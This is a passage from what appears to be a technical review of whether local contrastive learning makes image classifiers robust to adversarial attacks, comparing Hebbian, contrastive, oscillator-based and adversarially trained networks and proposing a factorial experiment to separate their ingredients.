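| Adaptive attack on hidden distances | No | No |
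| Adversarially trained network of the same size | No | Only in the supplement |

The most serious gap is the lack of a many-step attack. FGSM gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and that bound can be very loose for networks that separate classes in their hidden layers. Mustafa and colleagues' defence looked strong under FGSM, but AutoAttack later reduced the accuracy of a network trained with it to almost zero. That network was trained end to end, so its failure doesn't prove that locally trained networks would fail too, but it does show that a network can do well under FGSM and still have almost no robustness.

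Gradient masking remains possible because the tests didn't include restarts or query-only attacks. Ren and colleagues describe their attack on the two-digit network as using the trained weights, which suggests they avoided the mistake in the feedback-alignment tests. Saturated units or gradients that round to zero could still mask the gradient. An easy first check would be to report how many test images FGSM left unchanged because their gradient had vanished.

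The abstract of the geometry-aware paper claims robustness to white-box and black-box attacks. The main text supports this only with results on FGSM and Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise is not a black-box attack in the usual sense, because nobody chooses it to fool the network. A query-only or transfer attack would test the black-box claim directly.

FGSM also covers only the $\ell_\infty$ threat model. Xie and colleagues' theory concerns $\ell_2$ attacks, so their experiment does not test the case they analysed. Results can differ greatly between kinds of attack. At the largest budget, the FGSM-trained network of Ismalej and colleagues kept 53.3% accuracy under FGSM but only 38.9% under a one-step $\ell_2$ attack. The $\ell_2$ perturbations were shorter on average (1.50 against 2.63) but could change individual pixels by more.

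An adaptive attack that uses small pixel changes to try to move a hidden representation to another class's mean would test the proposed mechanism directly. If the attack succeeds, the separation between classes is not protecting the network. If it fails, that would be better evidence for the mechanism than any of the current curves.

Without an adversarially trained network for comparison, the tests can't show whether the method is a practical alternative to adversarial training. Outperforming an ordinary network under FGSM shows only that the method is better than no defence. Ismalej and colleagues trained 60 small networks, most of them adversarially, in about 26 minutes on one graphics card, so the comparison need not take long at this scale.

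Stronger attacks would also take little compute. The main geometry-aware network has about 2.8 million weights, so running the Square Attack's full 5,000 queries on all 10,000 test images would take about $1.4\times10^{14}$ multiplications. A modern graphics card could do that in a few minutes at most. The code is public, so an outside researcher could run this test without asking the designers.

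At most, the published experiments show an advantage under weak attacks. On small images, fully connected networks trained layer by layer with these losses, on clean data and with well-chosen settings, keep more of their accuracy under one-step FGSM than fully connected networks trained by backpropagation. With geometry-aware learning, clean accuracy is also similar. How much accuracy either method would keep under the worst change within the budget is unknown, and the experiments do not rule out accuracy close to zero.

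## Which ingredient brings the robustness

Ren and colleagues' networks differed from their backpropagation baseline in several ways at once, so even a convincing robustness result would not have shown which difference mattered. Other researchers have trained networks with only one or two of these features, and a few have removed features one at a time. Most had other aims, such as imitating the brain, and the attacks they used range from single-step FGSM to AutoAttack.

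### Local learning without pairs

SoftHebb is local but has no contrastive loss. Moraitis, Toichkin and colleagues (2021), in *SoftHebb*, trained a single hidden layer of 2,000 units without labels, pairs or an error signal. They scale each image $x$ to length 1, and the learning rule drives each unit's weight vector $w_k$ to length 1 as well, so the unit's input $u_k=w_k^\top x$ is the cosine of the angle between them. A softmax turns these inputs into activities $y_k$ that sum to 1, which makes the units compete. The weight from pixel $i$ to unit $k$ then changes by

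$$\Delta w_{ik}=\eta\,y_k\,(x_i-u_k w_{ik}),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Each unit moves towards the images to which it responds most strongly, and under the paper's assumptions it settles at the average of one cluster of images, rescaled to length 1. A linear readout trained with labels completes the network.

On MNIST, SoftHebb had 97.8% clean accuracy, compared with 98.7% for a backpropagation network of the same size. Moraitis and colleagues attacked both with 200 steps of PGD and five random restarts, a much stronger test than the FGSM attacks on the Fermi-Bose machine. The backpropagation network's accuracy fell to about 50% at a budget of 16/255 and to zero at 64/255. SoftHebb's accuracy did not fall to about 50% until 64/255. SoftHebb was also more robust on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing.

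Two control experiments narrow down the cause. A backpropagation network with a softmax in its hidden layer was still less robust than SoftHebb, so the softmax alone is not enough. Features from K-means clustering and principal component analysis, which also need no labels, were less robust too. But these two methods lost too much clean accuracy with a softmax, so this comparison changed the activation function as well as the learning rule.

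The SoftHebb update rule suggests an explanation. If a pixel is black in every training image, $x_i=0$ and the weight change becomes $-\eta\,y_k u_k w_{ik}$, which shrinks the weight towards zero when $u_k$ is positive. SoftHebb therefore removes a sensitivity to such pixels that the Fermi-Bose attraction and repulsion leave in place. This effect comes from the rule's decay term, not from locality, and a penalty on large weights would have a similar effect in end-to-end training. A backpropagation network with the same weight penalty and normalised weights would have been a useful third control.

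The attacks on SoftHebb cover only these two simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, Moraitis and colleagues report clean accuracy (50.3%) but not accuracy under attack. *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback* (2022), which extends SoftHebb to several layers trained one after another, notes that the original was not competitive on that dataset.

A comparison of two local rules gives clearer evidence about locality. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations*, trained hidden layers with the rule

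$$\Delta w_{ij}=\eta\,z_j\Big(x_i-\sum_k z_k w_{ik}\Big),$$

where $z_j$ is the activity of unit $j$. The sum is the layer's reconstruction of input $i$, so each unit learns from whatever the layer has not yet explained. The output layer combines a similar rule with trial and error, in which random changes to the weights are reinforced if they lower the loss. Inoue and colleagues compared this network with a backpropagation network and with one trained by an older local rule from Krotov and Hopfield, in which units compete to respond. None of the three could have negative weights.

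Under FGSM, both locally trained networks lost accuracy more gradually than the backpropagation network. Under PGD with 40 steps, the Krotov–Hopfield network's accuracy dropped sharply, while accuracy under the new rule stayed stable up to a perturbation budget of 0.1 and then fell steadily. Local learning is therefore not enough for robustness, and FGSM did not reveal this difference between the two local rules.

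Sparse weights alone don't make a network robust either. About 90% of the weights were zero in both the network trained with the new rule and the one trained by backpropagation, but only the network trained with the new rule resisted PGD. In the Krotov–Hopfield network, about 67% of the weights were zero.

It is less certain that the new rule makes a network robust. Inoue and colleagues show the attack results only as curves, don't name the dataset, and report no query-only attacks. A flat curve can also be a sign of gradient masking. The network's clean accuracy was low, at 90.8% on MNIST and 34.0% on CIFAR-10 with non-negative weights, although the backpropagation network with the same restriction reached only 36.3% on CIFAR-10.

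### Layer losses and sparse activity

Hebbian/anti-Hebbian learning adds a loss at each of several layers but keeps ordinary end-to-end training. In *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations* (2022), Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow applied it to the first six blocks of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network. At each position in the image, they sort the activations of a block's $N$ filters from the largest, $y^{(1)}$, to the smallest, $y^{(N)}$. Training then tries to increase

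$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}y^{(k)}-\frac{\lambda}{N-K}\sum_{k=K+1}^{N}y^{(k)},$$

with $K$ set to a tenth of the filters and $\lambda=0.1$. The strongest responses become stronger and the rest weaker.

The blocks also contain two mechanisms that keep working after training. Divisive normalisation divides each activation by a measure of the average activity, so strong responses suppress weak ones. A threshold then sets all but the largest 20% of activations to zero. Cekic and colleagues removed each of the three ingredients in turn. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

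| Network | Clean | Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | $\ell_\infty$ attack, 2/255 | $\ell_2$ attack, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG-16 | 92.5 | 26.6 | 10.4 | 13.9 |
| All three ingredients | 87.3 | 64.0 | 21.5 | 27.6 |
| Without the layer loss | 89.7 | 50.4 | 8.8 | 11.7 |
| Without divisive normalisation | 90.4 | 46.7 | 12.3 | 17.4 |
| Without the threshold | 89.9 | 37.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 |

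The layer loss contributes to robustness, since removing it cuts accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack from 21.5% to 8.8%. But it helps only in combination with the other ingredients. With the layer loss and divisive normalisation but no threshold, the network is less robust than ordinary VGG-16. If the effects of removing each ingredient added up, removing all three would lower robust accuracy by $12.7+9.2+17.8=39.7$ points, which is more than the full network's total of 21.5%. The actual gap between the full network and ordinary VGG-16 is 11.1 points.

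The threshold makes the largest difference to robustness. This calls for caution because the threshold works much like the k-winners-take-all defence, which failed against attacks that averaged the gradient over noisy copies of each image. Cekic and colleagues used AutoAttack, found that gradient-free attacks did no additional damage, and concluded that gradient masking does not explain the robustness. But AutoAttack did not fully break k-winners-take-all either, so the gradient-averaging attack would be a natural test here.

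Even if the improvement is real, it is small. The attacks use only a quarter of the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget for CIFAR-10, and the network still misclassifies nearly four-fifths of the attacked images. The benefit is much larger for random noise. An earlier workshop version, *Layerwise Hebbian/anti-Hebbian (HaH) Learning In Deep Networks*, also emphasises resistance to image corruptions. Neither version tests locality, because the error signal from the final layer still reaches every block.

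### Contrastive losses trained end to end

Training the same network end to end with different losses isolates the effect of the contrastive loss. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) did this in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, using a 50-layer residual network, nearly identical augmentation and 1,000 passes through the data. They compared cross-entropy, the supervised contrastive loss of Khosla and colleagues, and SimCLR, which uses no labels. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

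| Dataset and loss | Clean | FGSM, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 95.4 | 29.6 | 18.6 |
| CIFAR-10, supervised contrastive | 95.5 | 38.8 | 24.3 |
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 92.7 | 26.8 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 74.9 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| CIFAR-100, supervised contrastive | 76.3 | 12.6 | 11.9 |
| CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 68.9 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

The supervised contrastive loss is the closest of the three to the losses used in local contrastive learning. Compared with cross-entropy, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10 but lowered it by 1.7 points on CIFAR-100. These tests used only an eighth of the standard perturbation budget. At the standard budget of 8/255, Gupta and colleagues measured 0.0% accuracy for both SimCLR and a supervised network, under PGD and under AutoAttack. The supervised network's clean accuracy of 95.5% suggests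 it was the one trained with the supervised contrastive loss.

The same kind of network may have kept 38.8% accuracy under FGSM but 0% under PGD at the same budget. If it did, FGSM results for the Fermi-Bose machine and geometry-aware learning could overstate robustness just as much. The same problem limits *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Through Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2024), which adds a margin to the contrastive loss and reports better accuracy on CIFAR-100 under FGSM.

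Gupta and colleagues attribute SimCLR's weakness to false negatives, which are pairs of images from the same class that the loss pushes apart. Without labels, the loss spreads individual images evenly over the representation space, so the classes are broad and close together. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between images of different classes was 1.19 times the average distance within a class for SimCLR and 1.98 times for the supervised contrastive network.

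They tested this explanation by removing likely false negatives during training. The loss stopped counting another image as a negative if the similarity between its representation and the anchor's exceeded a threshold, which fell during training as the similarities became more reliable. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, closing about half the gap to the supervised contrastive network. The choice of negatives therefore matters, which favours label-based pairs like those in the Fermi-Bose machine. But the supervised contrastive network's high ratio did not protect it at 8/255. If the ratio of 1.98 refers to plain distances, the ratio of squared distances would be close to 4, above any target that Ren and colleagues used in their energy analysis.

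### Why two comparisons disagree

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. On ImageNet, they compared seven networks trained without labels to one trained with labels, all with the same 50-layer residual architecture. They averaged accuracy over many attacks, including universal perturbations, which apply one fixed change to every image. The supervised network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 34.5%, while that of MoCo v3, which is contrastive like SimCLR, fell from 74.6% to 40.5%. Çağatan and colleagues say this contradicts Gupta and colleagues' findings.

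Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of networks. Gupta and colleagues tested MoCo v3 only as a vision transformer, and Çağatan and colleagues also found that version weaker. Its accuracy fell by 51% or 61%, depending on the transformer's size, compared with 46% for the residual network. DINO, which uses no negative pairs, showed the reverse pattern, losing 55% of its accuracy as a residual network but only 42% as a large transformer, the form that had done well in the earlier comparison. The two groups therefore largely agree about the transformers but drew general conclusions from different architectures.

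SimCLR looks slightly less robust than the supervised network by accuracy under attack, but slightly more robust by the share of clean accuracy lost. Under the attacks of Çağatan and colleagues, it classified 32.1% of images correctly, compared with 34.5% for the supervised network. But its clean accuracy was only 68.9%, so it lost 53% of that accuracy, while the supervised network lost 55% of its own.

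The attacks also differ. A universal perturbation cannot adapt to each image, so an average that includes many of them is a weaker measure of worst-case robustness than accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack. Gupta and colleagues ran AutoAttack on ImageNet with very small perturbations, limited to 0.25/255. The supervised residual network kept 16.2% accuracy, BYOL (another method without negative pairs) kept 17.3%, and SimCLR kept 4.4%.

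The ranking also depends on how one adapts the network to a new dataset. When Çağatan and colleagues trained only a new readout for CIFAR-10 on top of the ImageNet networks, the supervised network was the most robust under FGSM, with 42.8%, and SwAV, a clustering method, was the least, with 19.4%. When they retrained the whole network instead, SwAV came first with 79.9% and the supervised network last with 62.3%. This reversal suggests that robustness is not mainly a property of the original loss.

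Robustness varied widely even among networks trained with the same contrastive loss, InfoNCE. MoCo v1 lost 71% of its accuracy under attack, v2 lost 52% and v3 lost 46%. Çağatan and colleagues attribute most of the change from v1 to v2 to a small nonlinear network placed between the representation and the loss during training. They also measured distances within and between classes on CIFAR-10 and found no meaningful correlation with robustness, which counts against Gupta and colleagues' explanation as a general rule.

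A contrastive loss has no consistent advantage in either comparison. It can improve accuracy under small perturbations if labels determine the pairs, but the benefit varies with the dataset and disappeared at the standard CIFAR-10 perturbation budget.

### A locally trained front end

Layerwise complexity-matched learning brings together local training and a loss on pairs of images. Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli introduced it in *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023). They train two successive stages separately, without labels, as a model of the early visual cortex of primates. A positive pair consists of two slightly deformed versions of the same image patch. The loss has the same form as Barlow Twins:

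$$L=\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\lambda\sum_{i\ne j}C_{ij}^2,$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the correlation, over a batch of patches, between feature $i$ of one version and feature $j$ of the other. No term pushes individual images apart, but a stage that gave every patch the same representation would have no correlations to maximise.

"Complexity-matched" refers to the size of the deformations. Units in an early stage take input from only a small part of the image, so a large shift could move an edge out of that part. The deformations are therefore small in the first stage and grow in proportion to the area a unit takes input from, so that no stage has to learn an invariance it could not represent.

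Parthasarathy and colleagues then froze the two stages and trained a deeper network on top of them to recognise objects. The complete network classified images unlike its training set better than standard and adversarially trained networks did, and its behaviour was closer to that of people. Neither result measures resistance to worst-case attacks. The deeper layers were also trained end to end, so an attack test on the complete network would have measured the combined effect of local and global training.

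### Oscillating units

By far the largest effect comes from a change of architecture. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, replaced ordinary units with artificial oscillators and trained the network by backpropagation on clean images. Each oscillator $x_k$ is a vector of length 1 in $N$ dimensions. For each image, the network updates the oscillators several times by

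$$x_k\leftarrow\Pi\Big(x_k+\gamma\Big[\Omega_k x_k+P_k\Big(y_k+\sum_j J_{kj}x_j\Big)\Big]\Big).$$

The matrix $\Omega_k$ rotates the oscillator, $y_k$ is the input from the image, and the weights $J_{kj}$ let neighbouring oscillators pull on one another. $P_k$ keeps only the part of this pull that is perpendicular to $x_k$, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ rescales the result to length 1. Habibi and colleagues suggest that if an attack disturbs a few oscillators, their neighbours can pull them back. This resembles error correction in a Hopfield network. A geometry-aware network has no such correction when it classifies.

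The network, AKOrN, has three layers with three updates each. Habibi and colleagues pretrained it with X-PhiNet before training it with labels. X-PhiNet predicts the representation of one view of an image from another and uses no negative pairs. They call the combination of AKOrN and X-PhiNet oscillatory predictive learning. They also pretrained an ordinary residual network, so the comparison covers both networks with and without pretraining. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with robust accuracy measured at 8/255 by the random version of AutoAttack.

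| Network | Predictive pretraining | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 82.17 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 82.04 | 0.17 |
| Oscillators | No | 84.99 | 64.98 |
| Oscillators | Yes | 86.81 | 76.63 |

Pretraining adds 11.65 points to the oscillator network and nothing to the residual one, so its effect depends on the architecture. Some of the gain may come from longer training, because the pretrained oscillator network used 3.4 times as much computation as the one without pretraining.

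The dimension of the oscillators matters even more. With $N=4$ instead of 2, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. The number of channels stayed the same, so 32 larger oscillators replaced the 64 at each position. A two-dimensional oscillator has one free angle and a four-dimensional one has three, so the number of free angles rose only from 64 to 96. Habibi and colleagues conjecture that two-dimensional oscillators are too tightly coupled for an attack to change features independently. The drop in robust accuracy at least shows that AutoAttack can break this kind of network, so the code does not block gradients altogether.

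The robust setting may not be stable. In a longer list of experiments, two runs with the same listed settings, including $N=2$, had robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%. Ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap, because the standard deviation over five runs of the main network was only 0.76 points. The lower figure could be a misprint, the runs could differ in a setting that isn't listed, or training could occasionally fail.

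### Is the oscillators' robustness real?

Habibi and colleagues ran more checks for gradient masking than most designers of such defences. The network starts its oscillators at random, so they averaged gradients over 20 random draws in AutoAttack and five in PGD. With five restarts, PGD reduced accuracy to 79.80% after ten steps and 76.10% after 100. The Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left accuracy at 81.81%, higher than the gradient attacks did, as expected when gradients are useful.

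In the transfer attack, Habibi and colleagues tested the oscillators on adversarial examples made with an ordinary 50-layer residual network. Accuracy fell to 70.59%, about six points lower than under AutoAttack, even though the attacker had no access to the target network. The white-box attacks must therefore have missed some adversarial examples, and Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that better attacks may lower the accuracy further.

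This also makes the benefit of pretraining less certain. Without pretraining, accuracy was 67.05% under the transfer attack and 64.98% under AutoAttack. If each network is judged by its strongest reported attack, pretraining adds at most 5.6 points to the measured accuracy instead of 11.65. Part of the reported gain may come from weaker gradients rather than from greater robustness.

The random version of AutoAttack contains only two gradient attacks and omits FAB and the Square Attack. The multi-resolution ensemble also scored well under this version before adaptive attacks broke much of its apparent robustness. A stronger test would be easy to run because Habibi and colleagues also trained a model whose oscillators do not start at random. Its clean accuracy was 85.25% and its robust accuracy was 76.81%, so randomness is not the source of the result. An outside tester could run all four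 parts of standard AutoAttack on this model and try larger perturbation budgets, up to the size at which every image can become uniform grey.

### An experiment that would decide

On current evidence, architecture is the most promising ingredient. Oscillators raised measured robust accuracy by nearly 65 points without pretraining, and thresholds and normalisation accounted for much of the smaller gain in the Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network. The contrastive loss alone has a weak and inconsistent effect, and no experiment has changed only locality. But the architectural features with the largest effects can also make gradient attacks less reliable, so part of their advantage may disappear under better attacks.

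A factorial experiment, which tries every combination of the ingredients, could separate them. Four choices would cover the main candidates:

- gradients either stop between layers or pass through the whole network;
- each layer's loss is cross-entropy alone or cross-entropy with a supervised contrastive term;
- the units are either ordinary ones or ones with normalisation and a threshold that keeps activity sparse;
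- training either includes a penalty on large weights or does not.

This gives 16 kinds of network. Five runs of each would require 80 networks for MNIST and another 80 for full-colour CIFAR-10. To isolate locality, every layer should have its own loss in all 16 kinds, and all layers should train at the same time. The local and non-local versions would then differ only in whether a layer's error signal can reach the layers below it. Most existing comparisons also change the loss or the training schedule. An ordinary network with a single loss at its output would be an additional baseline.

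The main effect of an ingredient is the average robust accuracy of the 40 networks that have it minus that of the 40 that do not. If repeated runs of the same network vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of this difference is about 0.45 points. The experiment can also measure whether the contrastive loss helps more when learning is local:

$$I=(A_{\text{local, contrast}}-A_{\text{local, none}})-(A_{\text{global, contrast}}-A_{\text{global, none}}),$$

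where each $A$ is the average robust accuracy of 20 networks. In the oscillator experiment, the same calculation for architecture and pretraining gives $(76.63-64.98)-(0.17-0.31)=11.79$ points. For local contrastive learning, $I$ is the most important number. If it is close to zero, the combination of locality and contrast has no special benefit, even if one of them helps separately.

The experimenter should tune each kind of network with equal care and choose settings by robust accuracy on held-out images, not by clean accuracy. Each network should also go through the full testing procedure described earlier. Otherwise, a threshold that only hides the gradient would look like a large effect of architecture.

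## Comparing the result with adversarial training

Adversarial training is the practical alternative to local contrastive learning for anyone who needs a robust classifier. It has improved greatly since Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The usual objections, that it takes too much computation and lowers clean accuracy, have also weakened.

### What adversarial training achieves

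The table shows averages from Bunzel's comparison of adversarially trained models. The last two columns give the loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, relative to ordinary networks. About half of the models are paired with an ordinary network of a related architecture because no one had published a clean accuracy for the exact one. The final column excludes these pairs.

| Images and budget | Models | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Loss, same or similar architecture | Loss, same architecture only |
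|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

These averages include models from as early as 2018, and the best models do much better. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, is the usual place to find them. Its CIFAR-10 leader under the $\ell_\infty$ limit is a wide residual network with 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. Its CIFAR-100 leader has 75.2% clean and 42.7% robust accuracy.

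A vision transformer on neither list does better still. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 95.8% clean and 75.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 82.5% and 44.1% on CIFAR-100. Under the $\ell_2$ limit on CIFAR-10, they reached 97.0% and 86.1%.

Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack alone and so puts MeanSparse first in all four settings. MeanSparse takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses small variations in its features. On CIFAR-10 it appears to raise robust accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3%. But RobustBench also reports an attack that replaces the MeanSparse operation with a smoother one in the backward pass. This attack lowers robust accuracy to 73.1%, slightly below the original network's. The same happened to the other two MeanSparse models on the RobustBench lists. The MeanSparse results for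 ImageNet (78.8% clean, 62.1% robust) and for $\ell_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10 (95.5% and 87.3%) may therefore be a few points too high as well.

Even a perfect classifier could not reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the RobustBench leader, includes a small study in which people looked at attacked images. The original label no longer fit about 10% of them. The realistic ceiling is therefore nearer 90%, about 15 points above the best models.

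How much clean accuracy the transformer loses depends on the model it is compared with. Its 95.8% is higher than the 94.8% of RobustBench's ordinary CIFAR-10 network, whose robust accuracy is zero, but 3.7 points below the 99.5% of the best ordinary model in Bunzel's data. An ordinary transformer trained on the same images with the same amount of computation would probably also have beaten 95.8%.

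### Computation and extra images

An ordinary training update has three parts of roughly equal cost: a forward pass, the gradients with respect to the activations, and the gradients with respect to the weights. An attack step needs only the first two. With $k$ attack steps per update, adversarial training therefore takes about

$$\frac{2k+3}{3}$$

times as much computation as ordinary training. This is 7.7 times for ten steps and 1.7 times for one. The usual count of $k+1$ passes is higher because it includes the unneeded weight gradients.

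The largest models also train on synthetic images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The RobustBench leader on CIFAR-10 used 300 million of them, and Wu, Song and colleagues used 50 million, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The generator can be trained on those same 50,000 images, so this doesn't require new photographs.

Wu, Song and colleagues trained their largest CIFAR-10 model for 10,000 epochs with ten attack steps per update. They used a TPU v4-256, a cluster of 128 Google AI chips, and report 3.18 updates per second with 1,024 images per update. If an epoch means 50,000 images, the run took about 490,000 updates and 43 hours, or roughly 5,500 chip-hours. An epoch can hardly mean all 50 million images, because the run would then have taken almost five years.

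The synthetic images improve both clean and robust accuracy. A smaller transformer trained only on the real images reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD. When 90% of the training images were synthetic, these figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. A shortage of data may therefore explain much of the seemingly unavoidable conflict between clean and robust accuracy. However, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, current methods would fall short on CIFAR-10 even with unlimited computation.

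### Adversarial training with one attack step

Adversarial training takes far less compute on small models. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty ways to reduce the compute it takes, using the same 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and no extra images. Training with PGD and weight averaging, which smooths the weights over many updates, took 7,027 seconds of GPU time and gave 50.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The best one-step method reached 50.1% in 2,937 seconds. Clean accuracy was 82.4% with PGD and 81.0% with the one-step method.

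This weakens the main practical argument for local contrastive learning, that it avoids the attack loop. Simple FGSM training took 1,996 seconds, so the best one-step method took about 1.5 times as long as FGSM or, by the formula above, roughly 2.5 times as long as ordinary training. In Mansur and Zylberberg's experiments, local training needed about four times as many parameters to match the clean accuracy of end-to-end training. If a supervised local network needed the same increase, it would take less computation than ten-step adversarial training but more than the best one-step methods. Labels may reduce the extra width it needs, but no one has measured this for the Fermi-Bose machine or geometry-aware learning.

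One-step training can fail suddenly, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. Within a few epochs, accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such network, trained with a budget of 8/255. Its FGSM accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255, because the network had learned to handle changes of particular sizes. This is another reason to distrust results that rest on FGSM alone.

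Their own method adjusts the step size to the curvature of the loss, which it estimates from gradients that training already computes. On PathMNIST, a dataset of tissue images, it reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.4% for FGSM training and 1.9% for two newer one-step methods. These newer methods had all looked reliable on CIFAR-10, but even there, one of the methods in Pan and Yao's benchmark averaged 32.5% under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs, so at least one run must have largely failed.

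Memory use is a separate concern. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) updated only the 5% of weights with the largest gradients under attack. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this reduced peak memory from 6.6 to 5.6 GiB. Robust accuracy was 41.6%, compared with 41.2% when they updated every weight, but clean accuracy fell from 85.0% to 82.6%. Training took just as long, since the code still had to compute every gradient.

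### Why robustness can lower clean accuracy

One explanation for the conflict between clean and robust accuracy is that some image features help to predict an image's class but are easy to change. Wang, Ding and Wang summarise two versions of this argument. Tsipras and colleagues showed that the conflict occurs for certain kinds of data, and Ilyas and colleagues traced it in real images to these features.

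An example in the style of Tsipras and colleagues shows how this works. Suppose the label $y$ is either 1 or −1, and each input has one strong feature and 100 weak ones. The strong feature is also 1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is Gaussian with mean $0.2y$ and standard deviation 1, so it barely predicts the label by itself. But the average of all 100 has mean $0.2y$ and standard deviation 0.1, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

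An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.4 can move the average of the weak features from $0.2y$ to $-0.2y$, which reduces the accuracy of a classifier that uses this average from 97.7% to 2.3%. The strong feature keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses it alone is still 95% accurate. Robustness lowers clean accuracy by at least 2.7 points here, and no training method can avoid this loss, because it comes from the data.

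If natural images have many such features, the same trade-off applies to a local contrastive network. Its loss rewards any feature that separates the classes in clean images, including fragile ones, so a network that gives up no clean accuracy would have to be vulnerable. But the example does not show how large the effect is in photographs. People recognise CIFAR-10 images well and are far less sensitive to these attacks, and the gains from synthetic images suggest that existing models have not reached the limit. On MNIST, robustness reduces clean accuracy only slightly at moderate perturbation budgets, so a network could plausibly be both accurate and robust there but not on CIFAR-10.

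### TRADES and newer methods

TRADES lets the developer control the balance between the two goals. Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the list of class probabilities that the network assigns to image $x$. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}\operatorname{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\operatorname{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when the network gives the clean and attacked images the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term.

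Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The clean loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With $\beta=5$, the divergence term contributes 1.13, about ten times as much as the clean loss, although the network still classifies the attacked image correctly.

A larger $\beta$ usually raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. But Wu, Song and colleagues found little benefit from a large $\beta$ with 50 million synthetic images. When they raised $\beta$ from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1% for their smaller transformer. Its robust accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.3% and was highest at $\beta=3$.

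Researchers are still narrowing the gap, mostly by small amounts. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images so close to the decision boundary that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can push them across it. Using weaker attacks on these images during training hardly affected robust accuracy, and a suitable attack strength improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other images made the network much less robust. They combined weaker attacks near the boundary with a term that makes the network's predictions change gradually between attacked versions of an image.

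Compared with standard PGD training, the combined method raised clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.7% and robust accuracy from 46.7% to 47.9% on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network. Its approach is nearly the opposite of local contrastive learning. Wang, Ye and colleagues want hidden representations to shift in proportion to a change in the image, as long as the label stays the same, whereas the Fermi-Bose loss is designed to remove all differences within a class.

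Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, used a diffusion model to generate images. During adversarial training, they also made the classifier's hidden representation of each attacked image resemble the diffusion model's representation of the same image. This improved clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

They also trained a linear readout on the diffusion model's representations, without using any attacked images. It was more robust than an ordinary network against small perturbations, but it was not competitive with adversarial training. A representation can therefore gain some robustness from training without attacks and still need adversarial training at the standard perturbation budgets.

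### What a fair comparison requires

RobustBench is useful for finding strong models but not for comparing training methods, because its entries differ in architecture, training time and data. A fair test of local contrastive learning against adversarial training would meet these conditions:

- Every method trains the same architecture on the same images, with the same augmentation and any synthetic images available to all.
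- The threat model and the attacks are the same for every network, with adaptive attacks added for each defence.
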